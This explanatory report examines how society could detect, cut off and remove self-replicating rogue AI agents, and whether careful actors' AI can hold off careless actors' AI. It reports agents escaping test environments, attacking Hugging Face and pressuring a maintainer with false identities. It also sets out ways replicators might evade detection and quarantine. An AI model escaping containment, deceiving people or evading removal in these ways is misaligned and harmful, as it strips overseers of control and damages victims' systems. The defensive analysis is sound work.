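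The checks have to happen before an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from a Saturday to a Monday, so access granted on the Wednesday would have come too late to stop it. An article in War on the Rocks calls for emergency admission during major incidents, and for verified and recorded access for government agencies and critical infrastructure.

Admitting more defenders also gives attackers more accounts to steal. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of its access, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 18% with 200 organisations and nearly 100% with 10,000. A stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights because the developer can close the account if someone notices the misuse in time.

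### Training models to attack

Some researchers want defenders to go further and train models specifically to attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts with the economics of hacking. Suppose an attack tailored to one small company succeeds one time in a hundred, and a successful attack brings in $10,000. Each attempt is then worth $100 on average. A human hacker whose time costs $2,000 per attempt won't bother, but an AI agent that costs $20 per attempt makes a profit. Small companies that were protected because attacking them was unprofitable lose that protection.

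Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders can prepare for such attacks only by first carrying them out on their own systems. Security companies already do this with human testers. An attacking agent could also help defenders decide which of many flaws to fix first by showing which ones actually let an intruder in. Zhuo and colleagues propose confining these agents to closely audited test networks and using what they learn to train other agents that can only defend.

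Both safeguards are less reliable than they sound. OpenAI's closed test environment failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A purely defensive agent may also be hard to build, because repairing a flaw takes much the same skills as exploiting it. The case for training attacking agents is strongest for organisations that can isolate them properly, and their weights would need at least as much protection as those of any other leading model.

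### Who misses out

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had admitted only about 200 organisations by June. Their work can also protect organisations without access, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But such repairs don't fix a town's badly configured server or a program that one local company wrote years ago. *The dual use gap* points out that attackers can look for weak targets anywhere, while defenders have to make each messy system work.

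AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes. They don't necessarily know who is most at risk, and IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that they lack the government's classified intelligence. It also notes that federal agencies and critical infrastructure seemed less involved than big technology firms. Glasswing's June expansion partly addressed this. Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting access can widen the gap between rich organisations and the rest. Her company works in the affected market, but small organisations do have less time to apply for access and fewer people to act on what a model finds.

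OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, critical infrastructure operators, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. That should remove the cost of the model for many of them, but they still need someone to test and install the repairs, and a small town may have one technician for everything. In Lawfare, researchers who helped coin the term "differential access" similarly criticise both companies for having no concrete plan to turn access into protection where the need is greatest.

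Poorer countries get access later. The national governments that OpenAI named as new partners in June were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, all rich countries. A hospital in a poorer country may run the same software as one in Germany and receive the same patches, but have older machines and no one assigned to install the patches.

Some devices will never get a patch, because the manufacturer has closed, stopped supporting them or never provided a way to update them. Industrial sensors and other connected equipment can stay in use for 20 years. Finding more flaws in devices that can't be patched helps little unless the owner replaces them, disconnects them or puts them behind something that blocks attacks. SonicWall told customers in November to replace an old generation of firewalls immediately. Extending support is sometimes cheaper. Hackaday reports that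 Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027.

### Biology

Early access helps defenders less in biology than in software, because they can't patch the human body. If a model finds a way to make a virus more dangerous, even writing the finding down could help an attacker.

In biology, defenders can use early access fastest when the defence is mostly software. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. With a strong model, they could test whether a disguised order gets through and update their checks within days. Vaccines take much longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally quick, and producing and distributing enough doses took even longer. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, a vaccine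 programme that begins with early access would still be unfinished when attackers get a comparable model.

Toner therefore includes measures that work without knowing the pathogen in advance, such as broad-spectrum antivirals, disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. Writing in 2025, she thought the time to prepare for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. Suppose a country needs a stockpile of 600 million protective masks and its factories can make an extra 50 million a month, so that filling the stockpile takes a year. If the country waits to start until a closed model shows a dangerous ability, and an open-weight model with the same ability follows six months later, it will have only half the masks it needs by then.

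## Finding and removing agents that are loose

Patches and stockpiles limit the damage a loose agent can do, but they don't remove the agent. Somebody has to notice it, warn others, cut it off from the resources it needs, delete its copies and check that none are left. No single organisation can do all of this. An internet provider can disconnect a home with an infected device but can't freeze a bank account, and the police can seize a server but first have to find out which one to seize.

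### Noticing the agent

A self-replicating agent that carries its own weights has to move large files. Anthropic's researchers expect it to leave traces, such as transfers of several gigabytes to newly infected devices and unusual traffic between machines, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. The agent could make each transfer less conspicuous by stretching it over many hours, but it would then spread more slowly. If each copy downloads the weights from a public site instead, the traffic looks like an ordinary download.

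Internet providers can see traffic, cloud companies can see who rents their chips, and payment firms can see where money goes. Model hubs, the sites that distribute weights, can see who downloads them. But each may see only what looks like ordinary business, as with the student's website-repair agent.

A laboratory can see everything its own agents did if someone reviews the records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by Claude models at three organisations, which the company found by reviewing its test records. Anthropic published the findings nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped.

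Sometimes a loose agent's target notices it. In July AISI gave agents a hacking exercise, with internet access and some safeguards turned off, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised action in the real world. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that one agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

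The longer a replicator goes unnoticed, the harder it is to remove. If its copies double every three days, a week's delay means there are about five times as many to remove.

### Telling others

Software companies have long had ways to report flaws, but these don't fit agents well. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, there is no patch to issue and no flaw to catalogue. He expects reports of near misses to be the most useful, because nobody publishes them now.

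On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia, proposed a scheme for sharing such reports, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Hugging Face, Cisco and CrowdStrike helped draft it, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026), a Greek report. Members would have to report an AI system that:

- gets into or exploits somebody else's system without permission,
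- leaks confidential information, or
- keeps probing live targets after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report some near misses and keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its records and the credentials it used. 凤凰网's *AI智能体失控引担忧 英伟达等120家组织提议建立事故追踪机制* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the timetable. A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four working days. It would publish the basic facts within 30 days, where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90. Members would have to report an incident even if the target was believed to be a simulation.

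The immediate warning matters more than the formal report. Four working days can be six calendar days if a weekend intervenes, and a replicator that doubles every three days would quadruple in six. A deadline also doesn't help until somebody understands what has happened. Under a scheme like SAFE, the OpenAI agents' first escape to the internet in May might have counted as a near miss, and Hugging Face could have been watching for something similar.

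SAFE was still a draft open for comment in August. It gave companies no legal protection for what they disclosed, so a company that reported an accident could be giving evidence to people who wanted to sue it. Nvidia's Julien Soriano said there had been hardly any resistance, though agreeing with a draft is easier than reporting an embarrassing failure. Criminals won't report their own agents, but their victims and hosting companies could.

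Governments have so far issued mostly voluntary guidance. On 16 October, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing it. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that follows a criminal's instructions. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) stated that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

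Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and the agents people build on them urgently need independent reporting too. The public record is thin. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, while OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. A hotline covered in Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) encourages agents to report one another. Relying on such reports would be unwise, since more than 90% of the agents established on OpenAI's message board joined the attack instead of reporting it.

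### Cutting off what it lives on

An agent needs computers, electricity, a network connection and usually money and accounts. Companies can withdraw most of these under their own contracts, without waiting for a court order.

| What the agent needs | Who can deny it, and by what authority | Cost to honest users | How the agent might manage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Cloud companies, under their terms of service; police, with a warrant | A wrongly suspended customer may lose a website or a day's work | Hijack machines, or pay people to buy them |
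| Electricity | The building's owner or data-centre operator; a grid company only in an emergency | Everyone on the same supply loses power | Run copies at several sites |
| Network access | Internet providers and hosting companies, under their contracts | A household may lose work, calls and alarms | Use a mobile, satellite or neighbour's connection |
| Money | Banks and payment firms, under their contracts and money-laundering law; courts | A frozen account can stop wages and rent | Use cryptocurrency, human helpers or stolen computing power |
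| Accounts | Model providers, email companies and model hubs, under their terms | Locked-out users must prove who they are | Steal credentials, or run open weights |

Electricity is the least practical of these. A server with one data-centre chip uses about a kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater, so a power company would have no reason to notice it.

Cutting off an agent's income takes effect slowly if it has savings. At the earlier estimate of $48 a day, an agent running a 27-billion-weight model could pay for ten days with $500 and for more than three months with $5,000. Payment firms therefore need to find its savings as well as block its income. Companies that issue some digital currencies can freeze individual holdings. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in a wallet the agent controls, but an exchange can refuse to turn it into dollars. An agent that steals its computing power has no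 bill to pay, so freezing its accounts might not stop it.

Model hubs can remove a listing or suspend an uploader, which makes it harder for new copies to fetch the weights.

Identity checks on cloud customers would make it harder for loose agents to rent machines. In a 2024 debate about rogue agents, one participant said they had rented three servers the week before, each with eight leading data-centre chips, without an identity check. The US rule of November 2026 requires such checks in only part of the market. Identity checks also exclude honest people who lack the right documents, and an agent with money can pay somebody to pass them.

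Another proposal is to give each agent an identifier, a credential that other services can use to find out who is responsible for it. InfoCom reports that the software company Okta is building sample systems for agent identity on an open protocol called Cross App Access. Suppose the student had registered the website-repair agent. A hosting company that noticed a second copy could look up the identifier, write to the student and, if nobody answered, cancel the credential. Every service that checks credentials would then turn both copies away. Identifiers should work well for forgotten agents and honest mistakes, but a criminal's agent would carry no identifier or a stolen one, or would pretend to be a person. A service could try to catch such agents by demanding proof of humanity from everyone, but that would inconvenience many people.

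### Removing the copies

The best evidence on removal from homes comes from the Mirai botnet. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with a European internet provider that had several million customers, in which quarantine by the provider cleared 92% of infections in 14 days. Anthropic's post on replicators gives this figure, and NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* repeats it.

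The provider put some customers with infected devices into a "walled garden", where they could reach only 41 websites. Any attempt to browse elsewhere led to a page explaining how to clean the device. Other customers got the same advice by email, and a control group heard nothing for 14 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
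| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Told nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine helped, while email had no detectable effect. But most infections would have disappeared without either, probably because restarting the device removes Mirai. An agent could easily set itself to start again after a restart.

A capable agent might also get around this quarantine. The permitted websites included webmail, which an agent with an email account could use to stay in touch with other copies. Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form saying how they had fixed the problem, and an agent might be able to fill it in for them. Providers would need a stricter version for AI agents.

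The provider also worked from a list that included only about a tenth of the infected addresses another system could detect on a given day. Customers the provider doesn't know are infected stay connected.

Providers have little reason to do more, because quarantined customers call for help and may leave for a competitor. The provider that worked with Çetin and colleagues didn't quarantine its business customers or those of its cheaper brand. Noroozian, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, describes quarantine as effective but costly, but adds that many of the exploited devices are the providers' own routers. Cleanup also burdens customers. Bouwmeester, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues watched 17 of them try to clean an infected device and found that following the standard advice had real personal consequences.

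Police can sometimes clean devices without the owner's help. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware from hundreds of routers in the US that Chinese state hackers had hijacked. A court had authorised the operation, but American warrants don't normally cover devices in other countries.

### Whether removal can outpace growth

A simple model shows how fast removal has to be. Suppose defenders remove a constant fraction of the copies per unit of time. If 8% are left after 14 days, the removal rate is

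r = −ln(0.08)/14 ≈ 0.18 a day.

If the copies would double every D days without removal, they grow at a rate of ln 2/D. The population shrinks only if r is larger, which requires

D > ln 2/r ≈ 3.8 days.

At Mirai's removal rate, a replicator that doubles every five days would die out, but one that doubles every three days would keep growing. The Toronto worm doubled about every 1.6 days, and at that removal rate it would still have doubled every 2.7 days.

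The threshold is only approximate. Quarantine cleared about 37 of 40 homes, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 98%, which puts the threshold between about 2.3 and 6 days. Homes also weren't cleared at a constant rate. By the fifth day, 88% of the quarantined homes were clean, compared with 59% in the model, and the hard-to-clear homes that remained could have infected others again.

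The 3.8-day threshold is probably optimistic for an AI replicator. The control group's removal rate was about 0.10 a day, so quarantine added only about 0.08 a day. If copies survive restarts and are removed only by quarantine, the population shrinks only if it would otherwise take more than about eight days to double.

Speed is also of limited use if some devices belong to no cooperating provider. Suppose copies double every five days, new ones land on devices at random, and nobody removes those outside the cooperating networks. The same simple model then gives:

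| Devices with a cooperating provider | Removal at 0.18 a day | Removal twice as fast | Immediate removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Halves every 17 days | Halves every 3 days | No copies left |
| 95% | Doubles every 34 days | Doubles every 65 days | Doubles every 100 days |
| 80% | Doubles every 13 days | Doubles every 18 days | Doubles every 25 days |
| 50% | Doubles every 7 days | Doubles every 8 days | Doubles every 10 days |

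Unless every device is covered, agents on the uncovered devices keep copying themselves and reinfect the covered ones. Immediate removal on 80% of devices does less good than ordinary quarantine on 95%. A government with a limited budget might therefore do better to help reluctant providers join than to help willing ones act faster.

The model is too pessimistic if owners outside the covered group also restart their devices and restarting removes the copies. If those copies disappear as fast as Mirai did in the control group, 80% coverage is just enough to make the total number of copies fall. The model also doesn't account for real networks running out of devices to infect.

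### Checking that none remain

Çetin and colleagues kept monitoring customers for another 21 days after the experiment, in case an infected device had merely gone quiet, which an AI agent could do deliberately. They saw signs of infection from 15% of these customers.

If a surviving copy gives a visible sign on one day in ten, there is a 23% chance of seeing no sign in two weeks. That chance falls to 1% after 44 days, or after about 15 months if the copy gives a sign on only one day in a hundred. Weights and a start-up program stored on a disconnected disk give no sign at all.

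Waiting isn't enough, so the owner of an infected machine should erase it, reinstall its software from a clean source and replace every password and key it held. Searching for known malicious files helps less than it used to. ITWeb reports that Anthropic has described a Russian espionage operation in which agents rebuilt their malware whenever security software detected it. Defenders also have to look for what the agents left behind, such as the keys and code that later OpenAI agents found and used on 19 July.

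The organisation that knows the agent best should make the final check, though it can still miss something, as OpenAI did in July. A hosting company that deletes one customer's server can't know whether the agent has another account elsewhere, which is another reason to share reports.

### Emergency plans and extreme measures

Whoever finds a loose agent needs to know in advance who is allowed to stop it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends that anyone testing such agents keep network records and decide before each run who can pause the agent, who escalates the problem and who notifies outsiders. If OpenAI had planned to stop tests by default after an alarm, the alarm of 27 June might have ended them before the attack on Hugging Face, though such a plan would also have interrupted some experiments.

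Governments have begun to practise responding to attacks by rogue AI agents. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran four times for RAND, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by such agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response. In a real attack, the advisers might not know at first whether a foreign government was behind it, and bombing or sanctioning the wrong country could also start a war.

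Ordinary removal might fail against an agent that had spread worldwide and threatened the government or human survival. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and quickly.

One way to remove loose agents is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, a metal-clad building without windows would reduce the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

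Shutting down the internet would interrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems, and Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. The United States could try to disable the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters there. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Withdrawing the routes that carry traffic between networks would require control of large companies around the world. Physically cutting connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. At best, a shutdown would contain the agent, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

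The last option is to release other AI. One kind of program would copy itself onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue agent needs, while another would hunt for the agent and delete it. Both are speculative and could get out of control. Welchia, a worm released in 2003, removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch, but its traffic overloaded many of the networks it was supposed to help. Guan and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, adapting the Toronto worm to find and repair flaws. That seems much safer on a network whose owner has agreed to it.

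Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against such an agent, that countries need to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better than a nuclear pulse when defenders know where the agent is running. His pessimism therefore applies to an agent that has already spread everywhere, and we can infer little from it about the chances of catching one early.

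### Could a human-level agent be shut down completely?

In 2024, AI safety researchers argued about how hard it would be to find and remove loose agents. The optimists thought it would be hard to stop an agent from stealing money but fairly easy to stop it from spending the money on computing power. They expected agents to become easier to detect as their numbers grew, and to fall behind the leading laboratories because they would have far fewer chips. They also argued that if governments could agree to slow down AI development in general, they could surely agree to restrict the chips available to rogue agents.

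The pessimists replied that many untracked chips already existed, including those in gaming computers. Agents could pay people to buy chips in shops, set up fake start-ups to order more, and install them in ordinary offices or with hosting companies that ask few questions. If the agents split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own precautions, the police would have the same trouble they have with insurgents and hacker networks. One country with lax rules might be enough to keep the agents supplied.

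The main pessimist claimed only that a determined worldwide effort might still fail to get rid of all rogue agents. The pessimist accepted that the world could deny them most of the chip supply, and didn't claim that they could take over or even do significant damage.

Later evidence supports parts of both positions. The models that Black and colleagues tested had trouble keeping their computing power, which favours the optimists, though those models are now more than a year old. Anthropic's researchers sound closer to the pessimists. Writing about slow replicators on household devices, they advise people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

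The difficulty of removing every cell depends largely on how independent the cells are. If there are 100 independent cells and the police have a 95% chance of finding each one within a year, they will miss about five on average, and the chance of finding all 100 is only 0.6%. If five survive and their number doubles every month, there will be 100 again in a little over four months. But the cells would probably run on the same weights and could share the same habits, so a mistake that exposes one might expose many others. The police would then have a much better chance of finding every cell, but also a larger chance of missing most of them, because the agents might not make such a mistake.

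## Judging whether careful actors' AI can hold off careless actors' AI

If nobody can remove every loose agent, people will have to live with some, as they already live with computer crime. The damage would depend partly on the AI that everyone else runs. Careful developers, companies and governments could use their own models to repair flaws, watch networks and trace agents. It is uncertain whether this would keep the damage tolerable when attackers have models that are nearly as good.

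### Why the careful side might win

A safety researcher who replied to Dickson under *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* thought it would help if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, kept their AI under control, even if others ran misaligned AI without safeguards. The controlled models could defend against the misaligned ones, compete with them for resources and do research to keep the careful developers ahead.

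Competition for resources could stop a rogue agent that has to pay for its own computing power. If the agent earns $60 a day repairing websites and pays $48 for its server, it makes a profit. If honest companies with better models push prices down by a quarter, the agent earns $45 and can no longer pay the bill. Competition does much less against an agent that steals its computing power.

Careful actors will probably also have more computers. A criminal group can download the same open-weight model as a security company, but if the group can afford to run ten copies and the company can afford to run 10,000, the company can search far more code in a day.

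Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compares AI development to a race in which anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine that kills all the runners, but cautious actors who go too slowly let incautious ones get ahead. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors together will be strong enough to contain the rest, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. Once the cautious actors are confident that a model is safe, they should quickly use it for defence. If safe models have already found and repaired most security holes, an equally capable rogue model will have trouble finding one.

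Karnofsky doesn't expect this to happen by itself, because companies have little commercial reason to do much of the work, such as making deals to avoid a race or protecting weights from foreign states. He also warns that a developer can easily convince itself that its systems are safer than its rivals' and that it should therefore go ahead. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, so he now works for a developer that faces this risk.

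How much time safety work adds matters a great deal. If making a powerful model safe added 10% to the effort, a one-year project would take about five weeks longer. The usual lag of 4 to 7 months would cover that delay, but not the extra year needed if safety work doubled the effort.

Defenders may also get practice. An unaligned model that expects its developer to replace it within months has a reason to act at the first opportunity, even if it will probably fail. The first serious attempts might therefore come from models that defenders can still beat.

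### The strategy-stealing assumption

In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies a similar idea to AI. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them "a similar amount of flexible influence". Flexible influence is anything, such as money, computers or political power, that people can later use for many purposes.

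Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, and that the people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, the AI should end up with about 1% of the influence. To keep up, each group on the careful side needs its own AI that does what the group wants and is about as capable as the unaligned AI, though it doesn't have to be more capable.

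Christiano and the commenters on his post discuss several ways the assumption can fail:

- People might not know how to build an AI that is both obedient and as capable as an unaligned one.
- An unaligned AI might care more about the distant future than people do, and save resources that people would spend. Christiano thinks this gives the AI only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replies that even this could cost people much of the future's value.
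- People might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. That is worse than staying out of the competition, since it makes the AI's share larger.
- The AI's strategy might be too complex for people to understand, so they could not copy it.

Wei Dai sees a deeper conflict behind the last of these problems. An obedient AI respects its user's short-term wishes, including mistaken ones, while an unaligned competitor can do whatever works. Christiano answers that he has broader instructions in mind, such as acquiring flexible influence and keeping the user in control of it. The AI would act on what its user would want after careful thought. But it would then have to predict what the user would conclude, and the user may be unable to check the prediction.

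Even if the assumption holds, it is only limited reassurance for defenders, because it is about shares of influence rather than damage. A group with 1% of the world's resources could release a pathogen that kills millions of people and still have only 1% of the influence afterwards, and defenders could not undo the deaths by copying its strategy.

### What holds careful actors back

A careful actor's AI has to obey the law, which limits how it can respond to an attacker's AI that doesn't. A security company can delete a self-replicating AI from its customers' machines, but it can't legally break into someone else's machine to delete another copy. The police can get a warrant for that machine if it is in their country and they suspect a crime. An army or intelligence service can act abroad, but risks starting a conflict. If an AI agent gains power by legal means, such as trading, lobbying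 and persuasion, they may all lack grounds to stop it.

Obeying the law also gives defenders advantages. They can borrow money, hire people openly, go to court and ask cloud companies for help. Most ways of cutting off a loose agent depend on cloud companies' help. If the agent's owner wants it stopped, they can give permission to stop it.

Defenders also have to avoid harming the people they protect. An attacker whose program crashes half the machines it reaches can still use the other half. A hospital can't risk a patch doing the same to its machines, so it tests the patch first, and the attacker can strike in the meantime.

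Several imperfect defences can add up to a good one. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But this works only if every attack has to pass through every layer. Network monitoring won't stop a pathogen made in a private laboratory. If attackers can cause a catastrophe by succeeding in one area, excellent defences in other areas don't make up for a weak defence in that one.

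Another reply to Dickson argued that destroying is easier than protecting, so society must devote overwhelmingly more resources to defence. Careful actors' larger resources may then be worth less than they seem. If defenders must spend $100 to cancel each dollar spent on attack, even a budget 99 times the attackers' is slightly too small.

### How the balance changes with spending

That cost ratio is one way to express the offence-defence balance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, although scholars of war often treat it as fixed. If it were fixed and $3 million of attack just overcame $1 million of defence, $6 million would just overcome $2 million. But a wall along half a border is nearly useless, because the attacker goes around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it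 far more than twice as effective.

They apply this to software flaws that defenders don't know about. In their model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D, also at random. The attacker can expect to be left with

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all. With 100 flaws, the model gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker has | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one usable flaw |
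|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | About 1 | 100 |

When both sides increase their effort equally, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further increases help the defender, who leaves fewer flaws for the attacker to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of a ground invasion.

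The pattern depends on two conditions: a fully defended point is safe, and the defender can eventually afford to defend every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, 1% of the missiles get through, which is one missile in an attack of 100. If both sides spend 100 times as much, 100 missiles out of 10,000 get through, and the ship is much worse off.

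Better AI tools have much the same effect as attackers and defenders both spending more. In the long run, the tools should favour defenders if they can find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones. The short-run effect is less clear, and finding a flaw helps defenders only once it is repaired. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had repaired just 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Nobody knows how many flaws exist, but this low repair rate suggests that for much open-source software, better tools still help attackers more.

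### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Take a program with 100 flaws, of which defenders have repaired 95. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the five that remain, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

If defenders have repaired 99 of 100 flaws, an attacker has a 20% chance of finding the remaining flaw. Repairing the last few flaws therefore matters a great deal. But if ten attackers search independently for the remaining flaw, the chance that at least one attacker finds it is 89%.

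These figures assume that the flaws the defenders repair are unrelated to the ones the attacker can find. Suppose instead that the attacker's model can find only 20 of the original 100 flaws, and the defenders run the same model first. If it finds the same 20 and the defenders repair them, the attacker finds nothing, although 80 flaws remain. If the defenders had repaired 95 flaws at random, the attacker would still find one on average.

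Real models won't find exactly the same flaws, since results depend on the instructions, the tools and how long the model searches. If the attacker's model can find 20 flaws and the defenders' search catches 90% of them, the attacker still has two to use.

Evidence from before modern AI suggests that human hackers rarely find the same software flaws. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of flaws that were not publicly known and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them within a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe call that analysis the most sophisticated at the time but not conclusive. They suggest that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, which would favour defenders.

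Some evidence suggests they were right. For example, an AI tool and another researcher each found the same flaws in OpenSSH. Many developers also train their models on similar data or on one another's answers, which should make the models search in similar ways. But the OpenSSH cases are anecdotes, and an attacker could find different flaws by fine-tuning a model or letting it search for longer. A direct test would be to run a leading closed model on some code, run an open-weight model on the same code months later, and measure the share of the open-weight model's findings that the closed model had already found.

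Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if someone then repairs it. Even when defenders find the same flaws as attackers, attackers can still get in through any that haven't been repaired.

### Hacking, biology and persuasion

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology usually tips the balance towards attackers. A graph of deaths in conflict, one piece of evidence in this debate, shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that the graph is less reassuring because deaths don't measure the balance. Easier attacks might cause more wars but make them shorter, or frighten states into spending more on defence. The average is also a poor guide to any particular technology, and the balance probably differs between hacking, biology and persuasion.

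Defenders have the best long-run prospects against hacking. A patch is very easy to copy, and wherever it is installed, it stops every attacker from using that flaw. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) cites a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems competed to find and repair software flaws automatically. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. That is far better than 12%, but the teams didn't have to persuade volunteers to accept the repairs or hospitals to install them. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that the industry expected open-weight models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year, which leaves little time to get better at putting repairs into use.

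Biology looks much worse for defenders. Nouri reports that in tests, Anthropic's Opus 4 produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses. He proposes building the screening of DNA orders into the synthesis equipment, using a defensive model. The screening should stop many attempts, but it will sometimes miss. If it misses 1% of dangerous orders and attackers place 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Stronger protection would mean masks and clean indoor air for almost everyone, at a cost that grows with the population.

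Persuasion is harder to judge, because beliefs can't be patched like software, though people can listen to both sides. In a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. So AI can persuade people of the truth as well as of lies. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people that methods which made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A public health agency can't accept that loss of accuracy the way a propagandist can. Nouri wants models that detect fabricated images and coordinated accounts, but he says current detection tools aren't keeping up.

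A government should judge these three prospects separately rather than average them. If a pandemic weapon alone could cause a catastrophe, a government that has nearly solved hacking should spend its next dollar on biodefense.

### The argument for a decisive act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doesn't believe careful actors can keep defending indefinitely. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that once one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to within a couple of years. If a single unaligned AI of that kind would kill everyone, a careful first developer would still have to use its own AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building one. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, though he says this isn't what he would do.

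If a single failure would cause extinction, the arithmetic supports his view. Suppose careless developers make 1,000 attempts. To keep the total risk of extinction below 1%, defenders would have to stop all but about one attempt in 100,000, a level of reliability that no known defence against crime, disease or war has reached.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had criticised such plans two months earlier in an essay on "pivotal act" intentions. He argued that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. A company that plans to disable its rivals by force gives them, and their governments, good reason to fear it and race against it. Its staff may also struggle to trust one another. Critch would rather have many institutions bring about the same outcome legitimately than leave it to one company's AI. For instance, governments could regulate AI hardware.

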